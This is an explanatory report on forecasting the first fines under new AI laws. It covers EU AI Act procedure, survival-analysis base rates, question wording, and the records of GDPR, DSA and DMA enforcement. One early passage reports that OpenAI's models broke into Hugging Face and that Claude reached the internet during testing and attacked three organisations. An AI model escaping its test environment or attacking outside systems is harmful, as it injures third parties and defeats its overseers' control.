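# Forecasting the First Fines Under New AI Laws: When, Against Whom and for What

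## What counts as a first enforcement action and how one is forecast

An enforcement action is a formal step that a public authority takes against a company or person suspected of breaking a law. It may be a demand for documents, the opening of a case, a settlement or a fine. The European Union, some American states and cities, South Korea and China now have laws on artificial intelligence. Several of these laws carry very large penalties, which regulators have hardly begun to use. Forecasting the first fines means estimating when they will come, who will receive them and for which breach.

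The EU's AI Act is a good example because its first cases are taking shape now. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), supervises these providers, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it alone may enforce the rules on them. The highest fine a provider can face is 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

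### From incident to court

A case usually begins with a complaint or an incident. When enforcement began, the AI Office opened a complaint form, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The two companies now closest to formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, got there through incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent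 requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

A request for information is a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. It is not an accusation, but a company that ignores one can expect a second request and then a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Under Article 101, an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer is also a ground for a fine, whether or not the original suspicion is confirmed.

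Formal proceedings are the officially opened stage of a case that can end in a fine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may demand information and evaluate models before proceedings open, and in urgent cases may also keep a model off the market. Opening proceedings adds an official statement that a fine is now possible.

If officials believe they have found a breach, they then send the company preliminary findings, a provisional account of what it did wrong, and the company has at least 21 days to reply. The Commission can adopt a decision and set a fine only after that. It may instead close the case or accept commitments, which are promises from the company that become binding. A fined company can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Regulators elsewhere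 merge or skip some of these steps, and some laws add a cure period, during which an offender can fix the breach before any penalty.

Some cases end before reaching a fine, so the chance of a fine by a given date cannot be higher than the chance of preliminary findings by that date, and is usually much lower than the chance of a request for information. "The first enforcement action" could mean any of these steps. By the loosest standard, the first action against model providers came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna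 Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, applied the same loose standard in Dublin on 14 October when she said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules".

By a stricter standard, which counts only formal proceedings, there had been no enforcement action yet. Some of the October coverage blurred this distinction. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, for example, announced in its headline that the Commission was opening an investigation. That is fair as everyday language, since officials who demand documents are investigating something, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean formal proceedings. Seven weeks later, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or slip to January.

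This ambiguity affects a forecast on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Its market *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* covers action against a leading AI lab in 2026, and stood at 63% in a copy from May. The rules count a formal request for information as well as a fine, so the 63% was in effect a forecast of the easiest qualifying step, not of a fine. The rules also require a public announcement of action against a provider of the most powerful models. In August Virkkunen confirmed that some such providers had received requests but would not identify them, so whether her statement meets that requirement is open to dispute.

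### Where the clock starts

A lag is the time from a stated starting point to the first fine. The starting point can be the application date (when a legal duty starts to bind), the day the regulator gains the power to fine, or the opening of formal proceedings. For general-purpose models, the application date was 2 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The power to fine began on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Formal proceedings have not opened yet.

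If the Commission opens proceedings against a provider on 2 January 2027 and fines it on 2 August 2028, the lag is 36 months from when the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply, 24 months from when the Commission's power to fine their providers began, or 19 months from the opening of proceedings. One commentator could correctly write that the Act took three years to produce a fine, and another that the Commission finished its first case in just over a year and a half.

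For comparing regulators, the start of the fining power is usually the fairest starting point, because no regulator can fine anyone before it. The lag from the application date measures how long companies were under a duty before anyone was fined for breaking it. The lag from the opening of proceedings measures the speed of the procedure. It doesn't cover cases that a regulator never opens, and a forecaster who uses it has to estimate the opening date separately. Forecasters can go wrong when they take one kind of lag from one law and apply it to another. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, duties and fines both began in May 2018, so the first two lags are identical, but under the AI Act's model rules they differ by a year.

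OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in during that year, in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. PPC Land gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025, so a single company may have two models with different enforcement dates.

### Reasoning from past cases

There is no known fine under the Act's model rules, so a forecaster has to use cases under other laws. The reference class is the past cases that seem similar enough to forecast from. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the event happened in that class.

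In an invented example, ten countries adopt the same law on lift safety, and each gives a regulator the power to fine. Two of the ten regulators issue a fine in the first year after getting that power. Two of the other eight have had the power for only a year when the forecaster collects the data, so their second year has yet to happen. Of the remaining six, three issue their first fine in their second year, and three have still fined nobody when the data is collected.

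So five of the ten regulators are censored cases. They had not issued a fine when the data end, so the forecaster knows only a minimum for their lag. Leaving them out gives a base rate of 100%, which is clearly too high, because every remaining regulator issued a fine within two years. Counting all five as regulators that do not fine gives 50%, which is too low, because two of them have not yet had two full years in which to issue one.

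The solution is to calculate the hazard rate for each year, which is the chance of a first fine in that year given that there has been none before. In the first year it is 2 in 10, or 20%. In the second it is 3 in 6, or 50%. The chance of getting through both years without a fine is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of a first fine within two years is 60%. Statisticians call this survival analysis. For an eleventh regulator that has already gone a year without fining anyone, the chance of a first fine in the coming year is 50%.

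Real hazard rates depend on the stage of the procedure. The rate for a fine on a model provider during the rest of 2026 is close to zero, whatever the base rates from other laws. Even if the Commission sent preliminary findings on Monday 7 December, the 21 days for a reply would take up nearly all of the rest of the month.

The arithmetic is easy, and forecasters disagree mostly about which reference class to use, which can't be decided by formula. The Commission's earlier cases against big technology companies are a lot like the coming AI cases, but there are few of them. First fines under all new regulatory laws would make a much larger class, but most involve regulators and offenders that have little in common with the AI Office and OpenAI. It is sensible to try more than one class and see how much the answers differ.

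### Fines on AI companies under older laws

Claims about the "first AI fine" often concern an AI company fined under a law that isn't specific to AI. In the best-known case, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT on 2 November 2024. It found that the company had trained the system on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to notify the authority properly of a data breach and had no age checks. All of these findings fell under the GDPR, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes clear. The fine came about 19 months after the investigation began, which Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates to 30 March 2023. That lag is a good data point for GDPR enforcement, but the case should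 not be counted among fines under AI laws.

The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Establish, Then Escape?* reports that the court held the Irish authority had taken the lead because OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland by the time the Garante decided, and finds this reasoning unpersuasive. Days before the annulment, a court in Luxembourg had annulled a far larger GDPR fine, €746 million against Amazon. A forecast that OpenAI would receive a GDPR fine was right in 2024, but whether it was still right in 2026 depends on how the question was worded.

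### Wording a question that can be settled

Forecasters have learned to word questions precisely. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of asking whether Waymo, the driverless taxi company, will expand to London. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. The instructions for AI forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) start with the exact event, the source that will settle it and the date, and warn that "a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero". The forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, recommends a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively how the question turns out. "Will there be enforcement under the AI Act in 2026?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask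 what counts as enforcement. A Metaculus question by skmmcj (2025), *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?*, does much better because it specifies the law, the enforcement step and the period.

A question about "the first AI Act fine" also has to be clear about which authorities' fines count. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act outside the rules on models, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. A small national fine over an unlabelled deepfake could come well before any Commission fine on a model provider.

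A first enforcement action also needs proof that it happened. There is no good reason to believe the fines reported in *EU AI Act Delivers First Enforcement Actions*, an undated item on the news-summary site Daily AI Shots. It reports that the AI Office has fined three companies a combined €47 million over a hiring platform, a credit-scoring tool and a system for monitoring public spaces. The item doesn't name the companies. It credits an article in *Wired*, but neither that article nor any Commission announcement of the fines has been found. A copy of the item was online by mid-June 2026, weeks before the AI Office could fine model providers. The supposed breaches concern the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, and the EU has postponed most of those duties to December 2027, as the European Commission stated when enforcement began. In late August, Virkkunen described the requests for information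 as the Commission's first use of its enforcement powers under the Act.

Another such story, *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (Praesum.ai, 2026), describes three Commission decisions of 14 February 2026 with fines totalling €18.4 million, and gives countries and amounts for each case. That date was a Saturday, the duties in question were again the high-risk ones, and the article ends with a pitch to company boards. Such detail is easy to produce, and stories like these could wrongly settle a forecasting question that accepts "media reports", so the question should rely on the authority's own page instead.

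A rule of that kind can be too narrow, though. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, by the research institute Rethink Priorities, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the official answer was no because the question required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A fine by the Commission could also go unconfirmed. Article 101 requires the Commission to tell the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, about fines "as appropriate", but neither that article nor the implementing regulation requires it to publish them. Official pages can also change. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) page once held the decision against OpenAI and now holds only a notice that the decision has been temporarily removed. It is wise to save a copy of whatever settles the question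 and to allow a second kind of proof, such as a court document or a statement by the company itself, since a company has little reason to invent a fine against itself.

Dates need the same care. The Garante dated its decision 2 November 2024 but announced it only in December, so a question that closed at the end of November would have turned on which date counted. Put together, a usable question might read:

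> Will the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, in a decision dated between 1 January and 31 December 2027, Brussels time? Proof must come from the Commission, the Official Journal of the EU, the Court of Justice or the company concerned, and appear by 31 March 2028. Commitments do not count as a fine. A later court ruling that cancels or changes the fine does not alter the answer.

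The last sentence reflects a choice. Someone who cares about whether fines are upheld would instead wait for the final judgment, which may take years longer.

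## The GDPR: small national fines within months, large cross-border fines after years

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018 to almost everyone who handles personal data in the EU. Each country has its own data protection authority that investigates breaches and issues fines. Fines for the more serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

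*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal guide whose text evidently predates the first fines, correctly forecast that they would "fall far short of 9 and 10-figure amounts". In the first year, national authorities mostly issued fines of three to six figures. The exception was a €50 million fine on Google.

### The first national fines

A public hospital group at Barreiro, near Lisbon, received one of the earliest GDPR fines. After a tip from a doctors' association, inspectors from the Portuguese authority, the CNPD, found 985 active doctor accounts in a hospital with 296 doctors. Staff could also open far more patient records than their work required. The CNPD fined the hospital €400,000, of which €300,000 was for failing to restrict access to records and €100,000 for missing security measures, according to Bairrão's *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in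 Portugal*.

The date is uncertain, partly because the CNPD did not publish its decision at the time. Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement* gives 17 July 2018, 53 days after the GDPR began to apply. Sharma, in *GDPR Case Study*, gives October. A list of first fines in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) gives 15 December. October is the most likely. The inspection took place in July, which leaves little time for a decision by the 17th, and Sharma cites an article on the case from 31 October, which is evidence against December. An October decision means a lag of 129 to 159 days.

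Portugal had not yet passed its law implementing the GDPR, so the CNPD relied on powers from an older data protection law. The hospital argued that nobody had formally appointed the CNPD as the supervisory authority, according to IAPP's *Portuguese hospital fined 400,000 euros for GDPR violations*. Companies could try the same argument wherever governments have been slow to name AI Act authorities. The law Portugal passed in June 2019 exempted public bodies from fines for up to three years, and Sharma reports that the hospital would therefore not have to pay.

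Austria's data protection authority fined a company that ran a sports betting café on 12 September 2018, 110 days after the GDPR took effect. This was before Portugal's fine, if the Portuguese decision came in October. According to the Austrian DPA's *First Austrian Fine* (2018), the café's security camera filmed the street and public parking spaces without adequate signs, and the company neither logged its use of the footage nor deleted it within 72 hours. The announced total of €5,280 consisted of a €4,800 fine and €480 in costs.

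This fine did not stand either. A court annulled it in August 2019 because the authority had never specified whose conduct it was attributing to the company. Austria's highest administrative court refused to restore the fine in VwGH (2020). It added that the authority had charged the company with conduct from 22 March 2018, two months before companies could be fined directly for such breaches. Early cases under any new law are prone to this timing problem, because much of the conduct that first comes to light began before the law applied.

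The first German fine was less contentious. Hackers had stolen the data of about 330,000 users from a social media company and published it in early September 2018. When the company reported the breach on 8 September, it revealed that it had stored passwords unencrypted. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority fined it €20,000 on 21 November, 180 days after the GDPR began to apply and 74 days after the report. In its announcement, the authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2018) attributed the low fine to the company's "very good" cooperation. It did not name the company, but JD Supra identifies it as the chat provider Knuddels.

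These three cases were easy to prove. An inspector could count the doctor accounts and see where the camera pointed, and Knuddels handed over the evidence.

### Twenty-eight countries with the same law

A forecaster can treat each country as a separate draw, with the same law and starting date but a different regulator. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, mainly a study of web traffic, lists the first publicly recorded enforcement action in 22 countries. By 25 May 2019, within a year of the starting date, 11 of the EU's then 28 members (39%) had issued a fine. Seven more had done so by the end of August, bringing the total to 18, and the list has no further first fines up to late 2019.

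The list has errors. Its first Austrian entry is a €300 fine on 27 September, two weeks after the betting café was fined. It also includes some actions that were not fines, such as the British authority's July 2019 announcement that it intended to fine British Airways. The true counts may be slightly higher, but the pattern is clear enough to use.

In the first year, 11 of the 28 countries (39%) issued their first fine. In the next six months, 7 of the remaining 17 (41%) did, so the hazard rate roughly doubled. Extrapolating from that higher rate, about 22 of the 28 would have issued a fine by the second anniversary.

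The chance of a first fine was also uneven within the first year. If each of the 28 countries had a 39% chance of a first fine in that year, spread evenly over the months, the first fine anywhere in the EU would have come after about 26 days on average. If Austria was first, it took 110 days, and the model gives a wait that long a probability of less than 2%. The model fails because an authority has to receive a complaint, investigate it and hear the other side before it can fine anyone. For a new law, the chance of a fine in the first few months is therefore much lower than an even share of the yearly chance.

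The first fine also tends to come sooner when there are more regulators, because with 28 of them, one is likely to be quick. The first GDPR fine in the EU came within about four months, but almost 13 months passed before half of the countries had issued one. The 13 months are the better comparison for the AI Act's model rules, because the AI Office is their only enforcer.

Most first fines were small. In half of the 18 countries with a recorded amount, the first fine was €20,000 or less. Those fined included a Maltese land authority, a Swedish school, the Spanish football league and a Romanian bank. Google was the only global technology company among the recipients.

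The early fines that followed were similar. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020), in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, studied 294 cases that a law firm had collected up to September 2020. They kept only those with an official document and machine-translated the ones not in English. Most fines fell between about €400 and €163,000. Two-thirds of the decisions cited the GDPR's general principles, its rule that data processing needs a legal basis, or both. Information security was the next most common ground.

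They then used regression to see what explained the size of a fine. The articles an offender had broken explained about 14% of the variation (adjusted for the number of variables). Adding the year, the country and the type of offender raised this to 51%, though the type of offender contributed little. So in those years the size of a fine depended more on where and when an authority brought the case than on which article the offender had broken. The sample has gaps, though, with many Spanish decisions and probably too few German ones.

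Ruohonen and Hjerppe also trained models to predict the fines and reported an average error of "less than ten euros". They almost certainly misread their own results. Their regressions used the logarithm of the fine, and an error of 2 on that scale means a prediction is wrong by a factor of about seven. If the model predicted €50,000, an error of that size would put the actual fine at about €7,000 or €370,000.

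*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, describes how Presthus and Sønslien analysed the content of 277 sanctions and then questioned authorities about their reasoning. The review reports fines ranging from €90 to €50 million.

Most fines stayed small. In July 2023 about 60% of the roughly 2,000 fines on a public tracking site were below €10,000, according to *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023). But by January 2026 fines totalled about €7.1 billion, of which the Irish Data Protection Commission alone had imposed about €4.04 billion, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The largest fines concerned transfers of data abroad and consent to advertising, not security breaches.

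### The one-stop-shop rule

Ireland's share is so large because of a rule called the one-stop shop. When a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute, and the lead authority issues the final decision.

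The French fine on Google came early because this rule did not apply. Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, complained to the French authority, the CNIL, on 25 and 28 May 2018. Google had its European headquarters in Dublin, but the CNIL concluded that the Dublin office did not yet make the decisions about the data processing in question. Google therefore had no main establishment in the EU for this purpose, and no authority had the lead. On 21 January 2019, 241 days after the first complaint, the CNIL fined Google €50 million for failing to inform Android users properly and to obtain valid consent for personalised advertising. The next day, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data.

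On the day that noyb complained about Google, it also complained about Facebook and Instagram, and those cases went to Ireland. The platforms' owner, now called Meta, had changed its terms of service shortly before the GDPR applied, and argued that it needed users' data for advertising to fulfil its contract with them. The Irish authority accepted this argument in its draft decision, but other authorities objected and the Board overruled the Irish authority (Zhou, 2025, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*). Ireland announced fines totalling €390 million on 4 January 2023.

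One group filed several complaints about consent on the same day. The case in France took 241 days, while those in Ireland took 1,685, seven times as long. The comparison isn't perfect, since Meta's contract argument raised a harder legal question, but a better one is hard to find.

The dispute procedure accounts for only part of the delay. Ireland issued its first fine in a cross-border case in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and documenting it badly. The Irish authority had opened its inquiry in January 2019 and sent its draft decision to the other authorities in May 2020, 16 months later. The objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision took another seven months. The GDPR limits how long the Board may take over a dispute, but it set no deadline for the investigation. *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* records criticism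 of the Irish authority for "suspicious inaction" towards some of the large American companies.

The procedure also made some fines larger. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million for not telling users clearly enough what it did with their data. After the Board intervened, Ireland fined it €225 million in September 2021. Two months earlier, Luxembourg, where Amazon has its European headquarters, had fined the company €746 million over targeted advertising.

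| Fined | Authority | Date | Amount | Lag from 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting café | Austria | September 2018 | €4,800 | 4 months |
| Barreiro hospital | Portugal | probably October 2018 | €400,000 | 4–5 months |
| Knuddels | Baden-Württemberg | November 2018 | €20,000 | 6 months |
| Google | France | January 2019 | €50 million | 8 months |
| Twitter | Ireland | December 2020 | €450,000 | 31 months |
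| Amazon | Luxembourg | July 2021 | €746 million | 38 months |
| WhatsApp | Ireland | September 2021 | €225 million | 39 months |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Ireland | January 2023 | €390 million | 55 months |

Twitter's fine was not much larger than the Barreiro hospital's but took more than two years longer, so the delay depends less on the size of the fine than on the cross-border procedure and the speed of the lead authority. Zhou expects the AI Office's central enforcement of the AI Act's rules on AI models to be more efficient, but warns that the parts of the Act left to national authorities may repeat the GDPR's problems.

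### OpenAI in Italy, and the fines that courts annulled

The main GDPR case on generative AI began much like the French case against Google. When European authorities started to investigate ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each authority could act alone. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, but Italy's Garante moved fastest and temporarily banned the service. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced an age check.

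In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on radio and television, in print and online. But OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024. In May 2024, a report by the European authorities' joint taskforce noted that authorities should transfer pending cases to the lead authority when the infringements are continuing. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because of the Irish company.

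The Google and OpenAI cases differ mainly in timing. Google moved responsibility to Ireland the day after the French decision, and France's highest administrative court upheld that fine in June 2020. OpenAI moved while the Italian case was still open. A slow authority gives a company time to make this move, and so risks losing its case.

No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by the time of the annulment. The Cross-Border Data Forum article recounts a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from another country's authority said that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear very soon, but it never did. Forecasters should give limited weight to such assurances, even from people with access to the file.

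Ireland's data protection authority has limited AI training without issuing fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. In August the authority went to court to stop X from using such posts to train its Grok chatbot, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

Of the table's four fines from the GDPR's first eight months, the Austrian one was overturned in court, and a later law apparently spared the Portuguese hospital from paying. Courts also overturned Italy's fine on OpenAI and Luxembourg's on Amazon. These cases are too few and too prominent to give a reliable annulment rate. But a company can win in court even if it broke the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the Luxembourg court confirmed Amazon's breaches but sent the case back because the authority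 had not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and had not considered all the alternatives to a fine.

The Court of Justice of the EU spelled out the requirement of intent or negligence in its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023, more than two years after Luxembourg fined Amazon. The same judgment held that an authority can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person. The first Austrian fine had been overturned because the authority had not done this. Authorities that issue the first fines under a new law have to guess at standards that courts will set later, and a wrong guess can lose them a case even when the breach is clear. The AI Office will face the same problem as Luxembourg, since Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but it will not face the Garante's, because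 it alone enforces the rules on models.

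## The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act: the Commission's own record

The European Commission, not national authorities, will decide on fines for model providers, so its record under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the closest guide to what it may do. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced seven fines under these laws, against six companies. The quickest came 394 days after proceedings opened, and the slowest came after 858 days.

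The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties fall on services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) explains that these very large services must assess the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. They must also undergo independent audits, keep a public archive of the advertisements they show and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities supervise smaller platforms, which have fewer duties.

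The DMA is closer to competition law. It sets rules of conduct in advance for a few very large companies, called gatekeepers (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Markets Act*, 2026). At the end of 2025 there were seven: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (which owns TikTok), Meta and Microsoft (European Commission, *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, 2026). A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above competitors' in search results. Fines are capped at 10% of worldwide turnover (TechCentral.ie, *Apple, Meta hit with combined €700m in fines*, 2025).

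Under both laws, the Commission could issue fines as soon as the duties took effect. The DSA's duties took effect for the first group of very large platforms in late August 2023, and the DMA's took effect for the first gatekeepers on 7 March 2024. The Commission issued its first DSA fine about 27 months after the duties took effect, and its first DMA fines after between 13 and 14 months.

### X: from a request for information to a fine

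The first DSA fine went to X, Elon Musk's social media platform. The European Commission's public register of DSA cases lists the steps. On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Commission sent X a request for information about illegal content and disinformation. It opened formal proceedings 67 days later, on 18 December, and issued preliminary findings after another 207 days, on 12 July 2024. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, 511 days after the preliminary findings. The procedure lasted 718 days from its formal opening, and more than two-thirds of that time came after the preliminary findings.

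*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the three breaches behind the fine. X sold a blue checkmark that misled users about who had been verified, which made impersonation and scams easier. Its advertising archive was unreliable and left out too much. It also barred researchers from collecting public data on their own and made the official route to the data hard to use. None of these breaches concerned terrorist content, and the investigation into illegal content and manipulation of information, the original concern, remained open.

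Someone who predicted in October 2023 that X would be fined for spreading illegal content would have named the right company but the wrong breach. The Commission split the case and finished the part that was easiest to prove, which still took almost two years. Anyone could check that part by buying a checkmark, searching the advertising archive or reading the terms of service, whereas showing that a platform has done too little about disinformation requires a judgement about how much is enough.

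On 26 November 2025, when the Commission had not yet issued a fine under the DSA, the DSA Observatory published *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025), which asked "What's taking so long?" and pointed to geopolitics as well as the complexity of the law. The Commission fined X nine days later. Two years without a fine had been weak evidence that none was coming, because a case with preliminary findings was already far along.

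After the fine, X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on the other two breaches. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit, gave its opinion of the plan on 15 June 2026. It found the proposed changes partly adequate, but considered the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). X then had six months to carry it out, followed by an audit. If it keeps to that timetable, the changes will be in place in January 2027, more than three years after the case opened.

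### Temu and AliExpress: fines for poor risk assessments

The next two DSA fines went to Chinese-owned online marketplaces. The Commission designated Temu as a very large platform on 31 May 2024 and sent it a first request for information four weeks later, before the strictest duties took effect. A second request followed on 11 October. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October, about a month after those duties took effect, so it had done much of the preparation beforehand. It issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025 and fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026, 574 days after opening proceedings.

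The Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the company relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. It also failed to assess properly how its recommendations and paid influencers might spread illegal products. To test Temu's account, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and choke a child.

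The purchases mattered because they provided facts for checking a risk assessment that would otherwise be a matter of opinion. The method could also be used for AI. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess the risks of their own products, and officials or outside experts can test a model to see whether the provider's assessment was realistic.

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan. The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October, 151 days after the fine, compared with 222 days for X's plan. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that Temu promised stronger action on several violations.

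The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026, the largest DSA fine so far. According to its *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the fine was for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products and to take effective measures against them. According to a fuller version of the announcement, republished by the European documentation centre CDE Almería, AliExpress had overestimated how well its system for removing illegal products worked and had too few moderators for the workload. Sellers could avoid its checks by listing a product in the wrong category, and some illegal products stayed online for weeks after the company had detected them.

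The AliExpress case took 858 days, 284 more than Temu's, although both concerned marketplaces and risk assessments. One reason is its breadth. The Commission opened it on 14 March 2024 to examine illegal products, as well as advertising, recommendations, complaints, the tracing of sellers and researchers' access to data. Preliminary findings took 461 days, compared with 270 for Temu. AliExpress was also the earlier case, so the Commission may have had more to learn, though nothing in its announcements confirms this.

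The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was new, so later fines could be higher, as Jahangir (2026) concludes in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. If the Commission reasons the same way about the AI Act, the first fine on a model provider will probably be smaller than a fine for a similar breach a few years later.

### Promising to change instead of paying

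Peers describes commitments as, in effect, a settlement. The clearest contrast with a fine is between X and TikTok, both of which the Commission investigated over their advertising archives. On 5 December 2025 it fined X, partly over its archive. TikTok offered binding commitments and was not fined. It promised to show the full content of each advertisement, including links, and to update its archive faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The commitments addressed all the concerns in the preliminary findings of May 2025.

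Similar breaches can therefore end in a fine for one company and none for another. A forecast of the first AI fine has to account for whether a company wants to settle as well as whether it broke the law. Willingness to settle is hard to judge from outside because negotiations are mostly private, but public changes to a product while a case is open are one sign of it.

Commitments can also end a case quickly. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. The Commission made TikTok's commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened. This is by far the shortest DSA case, partly because TikTok could switch off a single feature.

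AliExpress benefited less from its settlement. On 18 June 2025 the Commission accepted its commitments on advertising, recommendations, the tracing of sellers and other matters, but on the same day it issued preliminary findings on risk assessment and mitigation, which the commitments did not cover. It fined the company 13 months later. According to its announcement of the commitments, the Commission may also reopen proceedings if AliExpress breaks them, if the facts change materially or if the company supplied misleading information. Accepting commitments on part of a case can therefore leave a fine on the rest just as likely as before.

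### Apple, Meta and Google under the DMA

On 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the first gatekeepers had to comply with the DMA, the Commission opened two non-compliance cases against Apple, two against Google and one against Meta. The five cases share a law, a regulator and a starting date, so comparing them can help show why some cases take longer than others.

The Commission decided three of the five on 23 April 2025, after 394 days. It fined Apple €500 million for what lawyers call "anti-steering", which here meant stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store or sending them there to buy. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription without ads. Munch (2025) explains in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with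 the DMA* that Meta should have offered a version that used less personal data.

The third case, over whether iPhone users could easily remove Apple's own apps and choose another web browser, ended without a fine. After proceedings opened, Apple improved the screen on which users choose a browser, made other default settings easier to change and let users remove apps such as Safari. The Commission closed the case on the same day it fined Apple €500 million over steering. Apple avoided a fine in the browser case because it responded differently than it had in the steering case.

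Google's two cases took 850 days, ending on 23 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in search, and €430 million for restricting how app developers on Google Play could direct customers to offers elsewhere.

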